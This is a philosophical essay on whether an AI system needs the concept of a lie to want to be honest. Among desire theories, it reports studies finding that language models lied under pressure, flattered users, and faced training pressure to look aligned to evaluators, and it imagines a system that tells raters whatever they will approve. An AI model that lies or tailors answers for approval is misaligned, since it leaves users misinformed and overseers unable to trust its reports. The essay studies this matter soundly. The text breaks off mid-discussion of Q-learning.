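# Must an AI system have the concept of honesty to want to be honest?

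## What the question is and the terms it needs

Whether an AI system must have the concept of honesty to want to be honest is a question in the philosophy of mind and action. It has become a practical question because developers mostly train behaviour into their AI systems, by rewarding some answers and not others, rather than writing it out as rules. Suppose a company trains a language model (a program that produces text, such as the one behind a chatbot) to answer factual questions truthfully, and the model now never asserts anything it believes to be false. It may still contain nothing that stands for lying. For example, it may have learned to answer that Paris is the capital of France without having learned that any other answer would be a lie.

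This model does what an honest speaker does, and more reliably than most people, which is a reason to think it wants to be honest. A reason to doubt it is that a toddler who does not yet understand what a lie is may report exactly what happened to the biscuits, and few parents would attribute that to a desire to be honest. The same puzzle arises about a system that avoids harm but has no concept of harm. Honesty is the clearer case because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes.

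### Dispositions, desires and concepts

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way when certain conditions hold, whether or not they ever do. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a glass wrapped in packing material, which will survive a blow though many philosophers would still call it fragile. It also describes a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but will break when struck if someone within earshot hates the sound and tears it apart. An AI system's past behavior is likewise imperfect evidence of its dispositions, because something may be suppressing a disposition or producing the same effect without it.

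A desire is a state that moves an agent to bring something about, given what the agent takes to be true. If Nora wants tea and thinks there is tea in the cupboard, she goes to the cupboard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), which introduces Nora, describes other familiar effects of wanting tea: she finds the thought of tea pleasant, her mind keeps returning to it, and tea seems to her a good idea. Philosophers disagree about what is essential to desire. On the most widely held theory, only the disposition to act is essential. On rival theories, the essential feature is the pleasure, the appearance of goodness, or the way a representation of the thing wanted drives learning.

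Philosophers call belief and desire propositional attitudes, because each is a stance that an agent takes towards a proposition, which is what a "that" clause expresses. Nora may believe that the kettle is on or want it to be on, and these are two attitudes to the same proposition. To say that a system wants to be honest, we therefore have to specify which proposition it wants to be true. It might want its answer to match what it believes, or it might want not to lie. These are different propositions even when they favour the same answer, and it is far from obvious that a system without the concept of a lie could have any attitude to the second.

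A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes such states as located within a person, animal or machine, while the things they are about often lie outside. According to Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, theories of representation have converged on two conditions. The state must reliably carry information about the thing, and the system must use that information in what it does next. Researchers look for the information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. They test whether the model uses it with an intervention, changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. For example, if a probe can read from the activations whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and erasing that information makes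 the model produce verbs that no longer agree with the subject, then the model carries the information and relies on it.

Even that is not quite enough, because a representation must be capable of error. Suppose that flies, and occasionally bees, set off a state in a frog's brain. The state misrepresents the bees only if its function is to detect flies. Otherwise it correctly detects flies-or-bees. Naturalistic theories usually explain this function by a history of selection, in which evolution, or training in a model's case, kept the state because of what it tracked.

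A concept is a representation or ability that a thinker can recombine in many thoughts and use in inference. Accounts differ on what concepts are. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats them as mental representations, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists abilities and Fregean senses (roughly, ways of thinking of a thing that different people can share) as the alternatives. Being able to sort things into categories is not enough to have a concept. English speakers hear /r/ and /l/ as different sounds without needing a representation of /r/ that they can use in deliberate thought. Similarly, a state inside a model might respond to every mismatch between an answer and the facts, even if the model can't use that state to think that flattery is often a lie or that the witness lied. Someone with the concept of a lie can think both, and can infer from the second that the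 witness did not believe the testimony.

### Lying, misleading, honesty and accuracy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the most widely accepted definition of lying as stating something you believe is false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In a story by Sartre, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes is untrue. He has lied even though the comrade happens to be there. Some philosophers don't require an intention to deceive. They think a frightened witness who gives false testimony that he expects nobody to believe is still lying. The choice matters for AI because the first definition requires a liar to have intentions about what other people believe, while the second requires only asserting something one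 believes is false.

A person can mislead without saying anything false. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but leaves out that she had a date with him last night. On the traditional definition, Mary has not lied, but she has not been honest, because honesty means not asserting what one believes is false and not misleading by other means. Honesty also differs from accuracy, which is the match between statements and facts. If George says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, but is wrong, he is honest but inaccurate.

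Accuracy is easier to define for a machine than honesty. *Truthful AI* (2021) defined truthfulness as a relation between a system's statements and the world, and argued that explaining AI honesty would first require an account of AI beliefs. It left open whether GPT-3, an early large language model, had any. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by defining a model's belief as the answer it gave consistently when it was not under pressure to say otherwise. They then compared this belief with what the model stated in situations that gave it a reason to say something false, such as drafting a press statement. They counted a statement that contradicted the belief as a lie, and a belief that contradicted the facts as inaccurate.

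Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Ten leading models of early 2025 lied in about 27% to 63% of the examples. Those models are old now, so the rates should not be read as current. The measure also has a gap, because the researchers built the intention to mislead into the scenarios and did not check for it in each answer. Still, knowing more does not by itself make a model more likely to say what it believes.

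### Four systems that answer alike

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that often runs to trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights to reduce the error. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it on sample exchanges and then on responses that people have ranked, so that it comes to favour the ones that raters judge helpful, honest and harmless. Some developers also have another model score each response against a written list of principles, and use that score in place of a rater's ranking. Either way, the reward depends on the response, and quite different internal arrangements can produce the same response.

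Four hypothetical systems have completed such training, and all of them know the facts. The raters judged every answer correctly during training, so the four systems answered alike and earned the same reward.

| System | How it arrives at an answer | What notion of a lie it has |
|---|---|---|
| A | Outputs the answer it has stored | None; it represents nothing about its own statements |
| B | Compares each candidate answer with what it holds true and discards mismatches | A check for mismatch, and no wider notion of a lie |
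| C | Chooses whatever it predicts raters will approve | A full one; it can define lying perfectly |
| D | Rejects a candidate because it classes it as a lie | A full one, which decides what it rejects |

A is a less extreme version of a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up its replies in a giant database of every possible exchange. Millière and Buckner point out that real language models differ from Block's machine because they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. A can also put a rich store of knowledge about the world into new sentences, so long as none of that knowledge concerns what it is saying.

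According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), when researchers can determine what a system assesses to be true, they can define dishonesty as stating something the system "believes" is false, and incompetence as stating a falsehood it assesses to be true. A system could avoid dishonesty in this sense by running only B's comparison.

There are reasons to worry that real training favours something like C. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes chatbots' tendency to agree with users whether or not the users are right. *Position* (2026) goes further and argues that user feedback rewards the opposite of honesty, and that training on preferences puts pressure on a system to look aligned to its evaluators. Both works give a reason why rewarding approved answers could produce a different system from rewarding honest ones, but neither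 shows that any actual model is entirely like C, choosing every answer by its forecast of approval.

C and D both have the concept of a lie, but only D is moved by it. An agent can have a concept without being moved by it. A competent con artist, for example, knows exactly what a lie is and lies anyway. Ren and colleagues found something similar in language models, which acknowledged in later self-reports that they had lied under pressure. The finding is only suggestive, because a model may be able to call an answer a lie afterward without having classed it as one while producing it. But it is still evidence against the assumption that a system that understands lying must therefore avoid it.

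### What is in dispute

Part of the dispute is over whether the word "desire" applies to systems like these. Park and colleagues describe two accounts. One treats beliefs and desires as patterns in what a system would do, and the other also requires mental representations of a suitable kind. Park and colleagues think that what matters for managing risk is whether a system behaves in ways that would count as deceptive in a human, and that philosophical debate should not delay the response. Two people could agree about every step of B's processing and still disagree about whether B wants anything. They would then be disagreeing about what desire is, or possibly only about how to use the word.

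Alvarez reports in *Desires, Dispositions and the Explanation of Action* that the most common view today is that desires explain actions in the way that dispositions generally explain their manifestations, and so as causes. But saying that a system answered truthfully because it was disposed to, at least on the questions it met in training, doesn't distinguish between A, B, C and D, because it is true of all four. A stored answer, a comparison, a forecast of approval and a judgement that something would be a lie are four different causes. To find out which one is at work, we have to look inside the system or put it in conditions where the causes lead to different answers.

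This raises the most important question, which is what the system will do in new conditions. If C faces raters who share the common misconception that cracking one's knuckles can cause arthritis, C will tell them that it can, and the other three will not. If a fault adds a false sentence to the candidate answers, B would catch it and A would print it. If a user asks for a line of dialogue for a play, B will discard the line for failing to match what it holds true, assuming it applies its check as described. D can recognise that an actor's line is not a lie and let it through. (Mary's answer about Valentino would get past B, and past D too if D has the traditional concept of a lie, though an honest speaker avoids more than lies.) The training record gives no evidence of these differences, because all four systems behaved the same way in training. This is also why studying behaviour alone,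 though sensible for deception that has already occurred, cannot answer the question here.

One answer is that the right dispositions are enough, so even A may want to be honest, provided that it would keep speaking honestly across a wide enough range of conditions. Another is that a desire must represent its object, in which case A has no desire about honesty, because nothing in it represents its own statements. A middle position holds that B wants what it says to match what it holds true, which is largely what honesty consists in, but doesn't want this as honesty. The most demanding answer is that only D wants to be honest, because it has the concept and acts on it. Others would drop the word "desire" and ask only which motives training forms and how far they carry over to new conditions. C could write the best essay on lying of the four, but none of these answers implies that it wants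 to be honest, so long as raters can be wrong.

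## The view that the right dispositions are enough

A system could want to be honest without representing anything about its own statements, if wanting something only takes a disposition to act in ways that bring it about. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) points out that even the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, who rejects this theory of desire, calls it the "standard theory". If the theory is right, having the concept of a lie matters only to the extent that it changes what a system would do.

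### Stalnaker's paired definitions

Robert Stalnaker set out an influential version of the theory in *Inquiry* (1984), where he defined desire and belief in terms of each other. An agent desires that P if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to make P true if all its beliefs were true. It believes that P if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires if P and its other beliefs were true.

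Nora, who goes to the cupboard for tea, fits both definitions. If she is right about what the cupboard contains, going there tends to get her tea. But the trip would fit equally well with a desire for biscuits and a belief that they are in the cupboard. Because each definition mentions the other state, we can't work out Nora's desires first and her beliefs afterwards. We have to find beliefs and desires that together fit everything she is disposed to do, including what she would do if she opened the cupboard and found only biscuits.

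Neither definition mentions how Nora thinks of tea. The P in Stalnaker's definitions is the object of a belief or desire, which he took to be a set of possible situations, usually called possible worlds. To want tea is to be disposed to steer towards the situations in which one has tea. Two descriptions that pick out the same situations therefore describe the same desire. A glass is half full in exactly the situations in which it is half empty, so someone who wants it half full also wants it half empty, whatever words or images go through her head.

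Stalnaker himself raised a difficult case for this account. In 1700 William III of England believed that England could avoid a war with France. A country that avoids a war also avoids a nuclear war, so it seems to follow that William believed England could avoid a nuclear war with France, although he had no concept of a nuclear weapon. Some philosophers think this is good reason to reject the account. Those who keep it have to accept that an agent can have an attitude to a proposition without the concepts we would use to state it.

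The same reasoning applies to honesty. There is a set of possible situations in which a system's answers match what it holds true. If the system is disposed to act in ways that keep it within that set, whatever the question and whoever is asking, then it wants its answers to match what it holds true, even if it has no internal label for the match. Wanting not to lie is a different desire, because an actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" says something he believes is false without lying. But on Stalnaker's account, the two desires differ only because in some situations, like the actor's, they would lead to different conduct.

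On this theory, what a system needs in order to want something depends on which dispositions count. Stalnaker's definitions concern dispositions to act. Other philosophers include dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as the pleasure that the hedonic theory treats as essential to wanting. If AI systems have no experiences, the hedonic theory implies that none of them wants anything, whatever concepts they have. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we can conceive of an agent who acts from duty and takes no pleasure in it. This reply is especially plausible for honesty, since people often tell the truth without enjoying it.

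### Desires as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists reach a similar position because they hold that an agent has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. The best-known interpretationists are Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett. For Dennett, treating something as a rational agent is a strategy for predicting what it will do, and anything the strategy predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

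Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, propose that a good explanation should yield predictions that are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and are easy to derive. Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground is easy to apply but predicts almost nothing, because we can't tell when the apple wants to fall except by seeing it fall. But if we say that a friend bought coffee because she wanted it, we can also predict that she will stop after several cups and may want more tomorrow. Atomic physics would in principle predict her behaviour more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

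Lederman and Mahowald give two reasons to find the view attractive. Ancient people correctly attributed beliefs and desires to one another even though they were wrong about biology. And if we met aliens who behaved much as we do, we could reasonably think they had beliefs and desires before we knew anything about their internal organs. Both cases suggest that what someone wants does not depend on the details of how they work inside.

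Interpretationists disagree about what evidence an interpreter may use. Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, follows the philosopher David Chalmers in separating Davidson and Dennett, who confine the interpreter to behaviour, from Lewis, who allows any physical fact about the agent. Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Chalmers adds a version for AI, in which the interpreter may use a system's internal computations as well as its behaviour. An interpreter with access to those computations could use them to tell A from B, while one confined to behaviour would have to wait until they acted differently.

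### Applying the view to language models

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the view to language agents, programs that give a language model a written memory and a way of making plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, one of these agents had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and worked their replies into its plans. Without that goal, little would connect these conversations or explain why the party took shape. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that every viable theory of this kind implies that language agents have beliefs and desires.

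The example is less useful for deciding whether concepts are necessary. Language agents store their goals in memory as English sentences, so the agent that planned the party had a stored sentence about the party. A philosopher who thinks that a desire must represent its object could therefore also count this as a case of desire.

Lederman and Mahowald consider language models without these additions. Models can solve mathematical word problems, keep track of objects in a story and reason about social situations, though imperfectly. Assuming that they have beliefs and desires makes it much easier to predict what they will do. Saying that they predict the next word is accurate, but it gives us no practical way of telling what a model will do. The assumption sometimes fails, for example when a model contradicts itself or solves a logic problem by using an accidental pattern in its training data.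 But people also shiver, misspeak and invent memories, and their beliefs and desires still explain most of what they do.

One of Lederman and Mahowald's examples concerns intentions. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe the person's life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him before. The reference would be easy to explain if the model intended the name to refer to him.

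Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue in the opposite direction. They think that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model asserts nothing, so it can neither lie nor be honest. The two papers largely agree about what would follow if a model had intentions, but disagree about whether it is more plausible that models have them or that "Marion Starlight" means nothing.

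Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend the interpretationist case at greater length in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). According to Thormann, they argue that beliefs and desires explain a language model's behaviour better than its weights and token predictions do, much as they explain a person's behaviour better than neurons do. They also discuss instabilities in the behaviour that are hard to reconcile with any settled beliefs and desires. For example, if a model answers a question truthfully but answers falsely when the question is reworded, a desire for truth predicts only one of the two answers. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have stable enough dispositions to act, and do not find the evidence decisive. Thormann also mentions the rival explanation that the model is playing a character, in which case the beliefs and desires belong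 to the character and not to the model.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers more cautiously describes the models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as showing the desire, which is close to what interpretationists think a desire is. Interpretationists can reply that the prefix is unnecessary. Geologists believe in tectonic plates because plates are part of the best explanation of the geological data, and they don't add "quasi-" to the name.

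### Thermostats

If the right conduct is enough for desire, very simple things may have desires. A thermostat, for example, tends to bring a room to 20°C in a range of circumstances. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Dennett replies that a thing has beliefs and desires only if attributing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact does. Anyone who knows how a thermostat works can predict its behaviour without mentioning desires. Thormann points out, however, that the attribution could be useful to someone who doesn't know whether the thermostat is digital or contains a metal strip that bends as it warms. Interpretationists therefore need to say whether an observer's ignorance affects what has desires and, if so, which observer's.

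Thormann instead defines weaker states, called generalized beliefs and desires, that even simple systems can have. The definition has two conditions. B(p) stands for the belief-like state that p, and D(q) for the desire-like state that q.

1. B(p) and D(q) together have the function of causing behaviour that tends to bring about q when p is the case.
2. The two states can vary separately, and each variation matters. The system could be in B(p′) with D(q), or in B(p) with D(q′), where p′ and q′ are sufficiently different from p and q, and either change would lead to different behaviour.

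A state's function again depends on its history, which here can include a designer's intentions. A desire can therefore fail to perform its function and lead to the wrong result, just as a belief can be false.

A table whose designer gave it four legs so that people could sit at it might meet the first condition, if we are generous about what counts as behaviour. Its belief would be "four legs are stable" and its desire would be "people sit here". It fails the second condition because a table that wanted people to stay away would have to do something different, such as removing one of its legs, and a table can't do that.

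A thermostat counts as having generalized beliefs and desires because its reading and its target vary separately and each affects what it does. These beliefs and desires can only concern the temperature. Suppose the thermostat reads 18°C and its target is 20°C, so it turns the heating on. It would turn the heating off if the reading rose to 22°C and the target stayed the same, or if the reading stayed the same and someone lowered the target to 16°C. Thormann contrasts this with an animal's warning call that always triggers flight. The call both reports a predator and directs the animals to flee, but it has no separate parts for the report and the directive that could combine in other ways.

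Thormann can easily accept this result, because the definition is meant to be weaker than the ordinary notion of desire, and Thormann agrees that a thermostat has no mind. A philosopher who thinks that dispositions are enough for real desire must either accept that thermostats want things or explain what else desire requires. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett mostly accepted that they do and tried to make this less surprising. He pointed out that the same device, attached to other equipment, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little about it concerns temperature. If we gave it more ways to sense and heat the room, its states would gradually become more definitely about the room's temperature. Dennett saw no point in this process where real belief suddenly begins.

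The second condition also has an odd consequence. If someone welds the thermostat's dial at 20°C, the thermostat heats the room exactly as before, but it no longer has a generalized desire because it can no longer have another target. An AI system whose only aim was to give truthful answers, and which could not be given any other aim, would also lack a generalized desire. It seems strange that a system should fail to want the truth because it could never want anything else. It may be better to treat this kind of flexibility as good evidence of a desire than as part of the definition.

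### Block's look-up machine

Dennett's reply works less well against Ned Block's look-up machine, whose conduct is as complex as a person's. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could fit in, say, an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and gives the next line. Block concluded that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster and that the only intelligence it displays is its programmers'.

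To adapt the example to honesty, suppose the programmers keep only the conversations in which the machine replies as one particular honest woman would, including when someone flatters it, threatens it or asks it for a line in a play. During the hour, its dispositions are the same as hers, but it only searches a list.

Lederman and Mahowald discuss ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. A person who talked to ELIZA for an hour might wrongly conclude that it had beliefs and desires, when treating it as a look-up table predicts its errors better. Block's machine does not make those errors. Predicting its behavior from its list would require searching the list, but anyone could predict it by assuming that the machine wants to be honest. On Lederman and Mahowald's own criteria, the desire is a very good explanation of what Block's machine does.

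An interpretationist could agree with Block that the machine is stupid and still say that it wants to be honest. Lederman and Mahowald stress that, on interpretationism, having desires requires neither intelligence nor consciousness. People who find this absurd may be assuming that anything that wants something must understand what it wants, which is the point in dispute.

Others would add a condition about the system's internal processes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a version of interpretationism on which being interpretable as having beliefs is enough only when certain background conditions hold, and one such condition might exclude look-up tables. Lewis's interpreter, who knows all the physical facts, could also use the machine's construction as evidence. Either way, conduct alone would not be enough. If the wrong kind of internal process can prevent a system from having a desire,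 we need a reason to exclude a look-up table but not, say, a system with no representation of honesty.

Nobody could build the machine, because the number of conversations on its list would exceed the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that he was discussing what intelligence is, and that a merely possible machine is enough to refute a theory about that. This seems right as a point about definitions, but the size of the list is still useful evidence about actual AI systems. If a real system spoke honestly across a huge variety of unfamiliar conversations, it could not be looking up whole conversations and would have to be using some more general method.

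### Truth or approval

Even if dispositions are enough for having a desire, it may be unclear which desire a system has. The raters made no mistakes in training, so the behavior of each of the four systems fit both a desire to say what is true and a desire to say what raters accept.

Stalnaker's way of pairing beliefs with desires makes this problem worse, because an interpreter can keep attributing almost any desire to a system by changing the beliefs that go with it. Suppose a system tells misinformed raters that cracking one's knuckles can cause arthritis. It may want approval and know what the raters think, or it may want to tell the truth and mistakenly believe the claim.

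Defenders of the view reply that we should consider more situations. The system may answer differently when the raters know the research, even though it has no new evidence about whether cracking knuckles causes arthritis. If so, an interpreter who still thinks it wants to tell the truth has to say that its belief changed with the audience. If its answer about whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon also changes to match what the raters think, the interpreter has to say that this belief changed too. A desire for approval explains all of these answers without assuming that the system's beliefs changed.

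Nobody has to run these tests for the reply to work. A system that only ever meets well-informed raters still has dispositions concerning misinformed ones. There may be a fact about which desire it has, even though we can't tell which from its record.

Some competing interpretations are harder to exclude. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis argued that we could always replace someone's beliefs and desires with a perverse set that fits their behaviour equally well. He thought the correct interpretation must also be reasonable. For example, we should interpret people as wanting a long life, and not as wanting a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks. This helps exclude bizarre desires, but it doesn't help us choose between wanting to tell the truth and wanting approval, because both are reasonable.

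Another proposal, from Siantonas (2023), is that the correct interpretation of an agent is the one that makes it best disposed to know things. In the knuckle case, this would favour the interpretation that the system wants approval, because it then knows what its raters think. On the interpretation that it wants the truth, it has a false belief about arthritis that it holds only when talking to certain people.

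We could also accept that there is no fact about which of the two desires a system has. In Imperfect Cognitions' *The Nature of Representation Interview* (2015), a philosopher suggests that to explain what is wrong with this, we have to say what role representation plays and what we would lose by allowing the deviant interpretations. In the case of honesty, we would lose the ability to predict how the system will answer when raters are wrong, because the two desires then lead to different answers.

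Looking inside the system does not remove the problem. Researchers have found internal states that seem to represent whether a statement is true, but Thormann notes that these states may instead track something that went along with truth in the training data, such as social acceptability. To find out, researchers would again need cases in which truth and acceptability differ. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues more generally that attributions of belief and desire to language models should start from behaviour, because finding a promising internal state and then labelling it a belief is unreliable.

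### Davidson on the concept of belief

Davidson was an interpretationist, but he argued in *Thought and Talk* (1975) that a creature can't have beliefs unless it has the concept of belief. He thought that having a belief requires understanding that one might be mistaken, and therefore grasping the difference between true and false beliefs. In *Rational Animals* (1982) he supported this with an example about surprise. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, then find it empty. You are surprised because you notice that your belief was wrong, and noticing this means having a belief about a belief.

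Davidson also held that desires depend on beliefs, so that a creature with no beliefs wants nothing. An interpretationist who agrees with him ends up requiring a concept after all, though it is the concept of belief rather than that of a lie. But anything that understands belief and falsehood already has much of what it needs to understand lying. Nothing in the description of A suggests that it could recognise one of its own beliefs as mistaken. B compares its answers with what it holds true, but it need not understand that what it holds true could be false. On Davidson's view, neither would want anything, including honesty.

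The argument from surprise is not very convincing. A dog that finds its bowl empty may stop, sniff and search elsewhere because what it sees conflicts with what it expected. This seems to require a change in the dog's beliefs, but not a belief about them. Davidson could say that the dog isn't surprised in his sense, but he would then need another reason to think that belief requires that kind of surprise. Other interpretationists do not impose this condition. Lederman and Mahowald emphasise that their version of interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires.

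### What the view implies for A, B, C and D

Without Davidson's condition, what each system wants depends on what it would do in situations it did not meet in training. A gives its stored answer to anyone who asks, whatever they would like to hear, which is the best reason to say it wants to be truthful. But an agent that wants something usually tries to overcome obstacles. If the cupboard were locked, Nora would look for the key. A does nothing when a fault adds a false sentence to its answer. A also fails Thormann's second condition because its stored answer, like the warning call, both records a fact and triggers the output, with no separate aim that could vary. A may have a desire in the thin sense in which the welded thermostat has one. Giving it ways to detect and correct false additions would be turning it into B.

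B's refusal to write the actor's line fits a desire to output only what it believes is true, but not a desire to avoid lying. On this view, B lacks the desire to avoid lying because it refuses, and its lack of the concept of a lie matters only if that explains the refusal.

C wants approval. It can define lying perfectly, but it would still lie whenever it expected raters to prefer the lie. D counts as wanting not to lie because it allows the actor's line and contradicts misinformed raters. Whether D wants to be honest in the full sense depends on whether it would also reject true but misleading answers like Mary's.

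A fifth system might have no concept of a lie but answer exactly as D would in every possible situation. On Stalnaker's definitions, it would want exactly what D wants. Such a system may be very hard to build. It would have to distinguish lies from jokes, honest mistakes, actors' lines and suppositions made for the sake of argument, even when a speaker's beliefs changed mid-conversation. Block's list could do this, but nobody could build it. A system of realistic size would need some internal way to track the differences between these cases, and it is hard to say how that would fall short of having the concept of a lie.

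## The view that a desire must represent its object

Some philosophers think an agent can want something only if a state inside it represents what it wants. They would say that Block's look-up machine doesn't want to be honest because nothing in it represents honesty, lying, or even the match between what it says and what it believes. The machine only searches a list, though it could reply exactly as an honest person would. If these philosophers are right, two systems could behave alike in every possible situation even though only one of them wanted to be honest.

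### The argument from explanation

Nora goes to the cupboard because she wants tea. If she had instead wanted fresh air just as strongly, she would have gone to the window. Her action therefore depends on what she wants, which philosophers call the content of her desire. The argument that this content requires a representation has four steps.

1. A desire explains an action by its content.
2. This explanation is causal, so whatever has the content must help to cause the action.
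3. The thing wanted can't be this cause, because it lies in the future and may never exist. The cause must be a state that the agent is in now and that stands for the thing wanted.
4. Wanting to be honest therefore requires an internal state that stands for honesty, or at least for what honesty consists in.

The third step is easy to accept in Nora's case. She hasn't drunk any tea when she sets off, and she never will if someone finished the packet yesterday. The fourth step doesn't specify how much the state has to represent. It might be enough for the state to represent the match between an answer and what the system holds true.

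Some people also have a disposition without the corresponding desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who is disposed to stutter but doesn't want to. Dispositionalists, who think the right dispositions are enough for desire, usually reply that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. But Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who doesn't want to double fault, but who believes that serving a certain way will cause one and becomes so nervous that he serves that way. Some philosophers respond that a desire must have the function of producing action, and that it isn't the function of the player's belief to make him double fault.

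People can also want things that no action could bring about, such as never to have been born. Someone could easily represent this, but it is hard to see what wanting it would dispose them to do. Dispositionalists can call it a wish rather than a desire, but they then need a reason for the distinction that doesn't assume their theory.

### Fodor's inner sentences

Jerry Fodor developed a demanding version of the view, beginning with *The Language of Thought* (1975). He argued that we think in inner symbols, which combine much as words do in sentences. On his view, to want tea is to have an inner sentence that means "I drink tea" and plays the role of a desire. A sentence's role is what the rest of the mind does with it. When Nora wants tea, the sentence combines with her belief about the cupboard and leads her to go there. If the same sentence played the role of a belief, she would think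 she was already drinking tea.

Goldstein and Levinstein explain that Fodor also required inner symbols to affect behaviour in ways that match everyday psychological reasoning. If a symbol appeared whenever Nora saw tea but only made her sneeze, it would not be part of a desire for tea. By the same standard, a system that wants to be honest needs a symbol for honesty that guides what the system says, given what it believes.

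In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett objected to Fodor with an example about a chess program. A programmer said that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know, but no part of the program meant "get the queen out early". The tendency resulted from other rules.

Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that such a tendency doesn't have to be represented, but that it doesn't cause the program's moves. States that represent particular positions and threats cause them. If Fodor is right, a system whose honesty was only a by-product of its other rules would not want to be honest, however useful it was to describe it as wanting to be.

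### Dretske on learning

An internal state may have a meaning that makes no difference to what the state causes. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske gives the example of a soprano whose singing shatters a glass. Her words mean something, but the glass would have shattered even if she had been singing nonsense. Dretske thought that learning could give meaning an influence on behaviour. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) illustrates this idea with a bird that learns to eat red pellets.

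1. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view.
2. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state goes with red pellets, which taste good.

The state now causes pecking, and it came to do so because of what it indicates. Dretske concluded that the state represents red pellets and that its content helps explain the pecking.

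A language model could acquire B's check in a similar way. Suppose that early in training, some internal state happens to occur when a candidate answer conflicts with what the model holds true. Answers the model gives in this state get low rewards, so training strengthens any connection that leads from the state to discarding the answer. The model ends up discarding such answers because the state indicated the conflict.

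But for Dretske, the bird's state amounts to a belief that there are red pellets in front of it. What the bird wants depends on what made the pellets rewarding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske thought that desires determine which states of affairs drive this kind of learning. The raters' approval drove the model's learning, and that approval always accompanied matching answers. Dretske's account therefore explains how B could come to believe that an answer is a mismatch, but it doesn't clearly explain why B should want a match rather than approval.

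Dennett asked why the connection between state and behaviour has to come from learning, when evolution or a designer could produce the same one. One answer is that otherwise too many things would count as agents, including thermostats and some plants. Dretske discussed the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, so something in the plant must track the season. Butlin finds this answer to Dennett unsatisfying and suggests adding that an agent must be somewhat independent of the information that went into its original design.

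Dretske concluded in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because he thought nothing could be both artificial and a product of learning. Butlin points out that this is surprising, because *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in artificial neural networks. Today's language models are both artificial and products of learning. Copied models are a harder case. If a company copies a trained model's weights onto a new computer, the copy has learned nothing itself, so on Dretske's account it would have to inherit the original's history.

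### Butlin on which artificial systems have goals

Butlin thinks that Dretske's conditions are too easy to satisfy. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, an algorithm compared its answers with the correct labels and adjusted its weights. The network developed internal patterns that correlated with pandas, for example, and training preserved the connections from these patterns to the answer "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

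AlexNet was trained with supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies the correct output for each input and outputs don't affect later inputs. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is only a number, the reward, and each action affects the situation the system faces next. To do well, the system must learn which actions lead to situations where it can get rewards. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and argues that it makes reinforcement learners agents.

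One method, Q-learning, shows how a system can come to value an action that earns nothing. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, it corrects the estimate in the direction of an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward it has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

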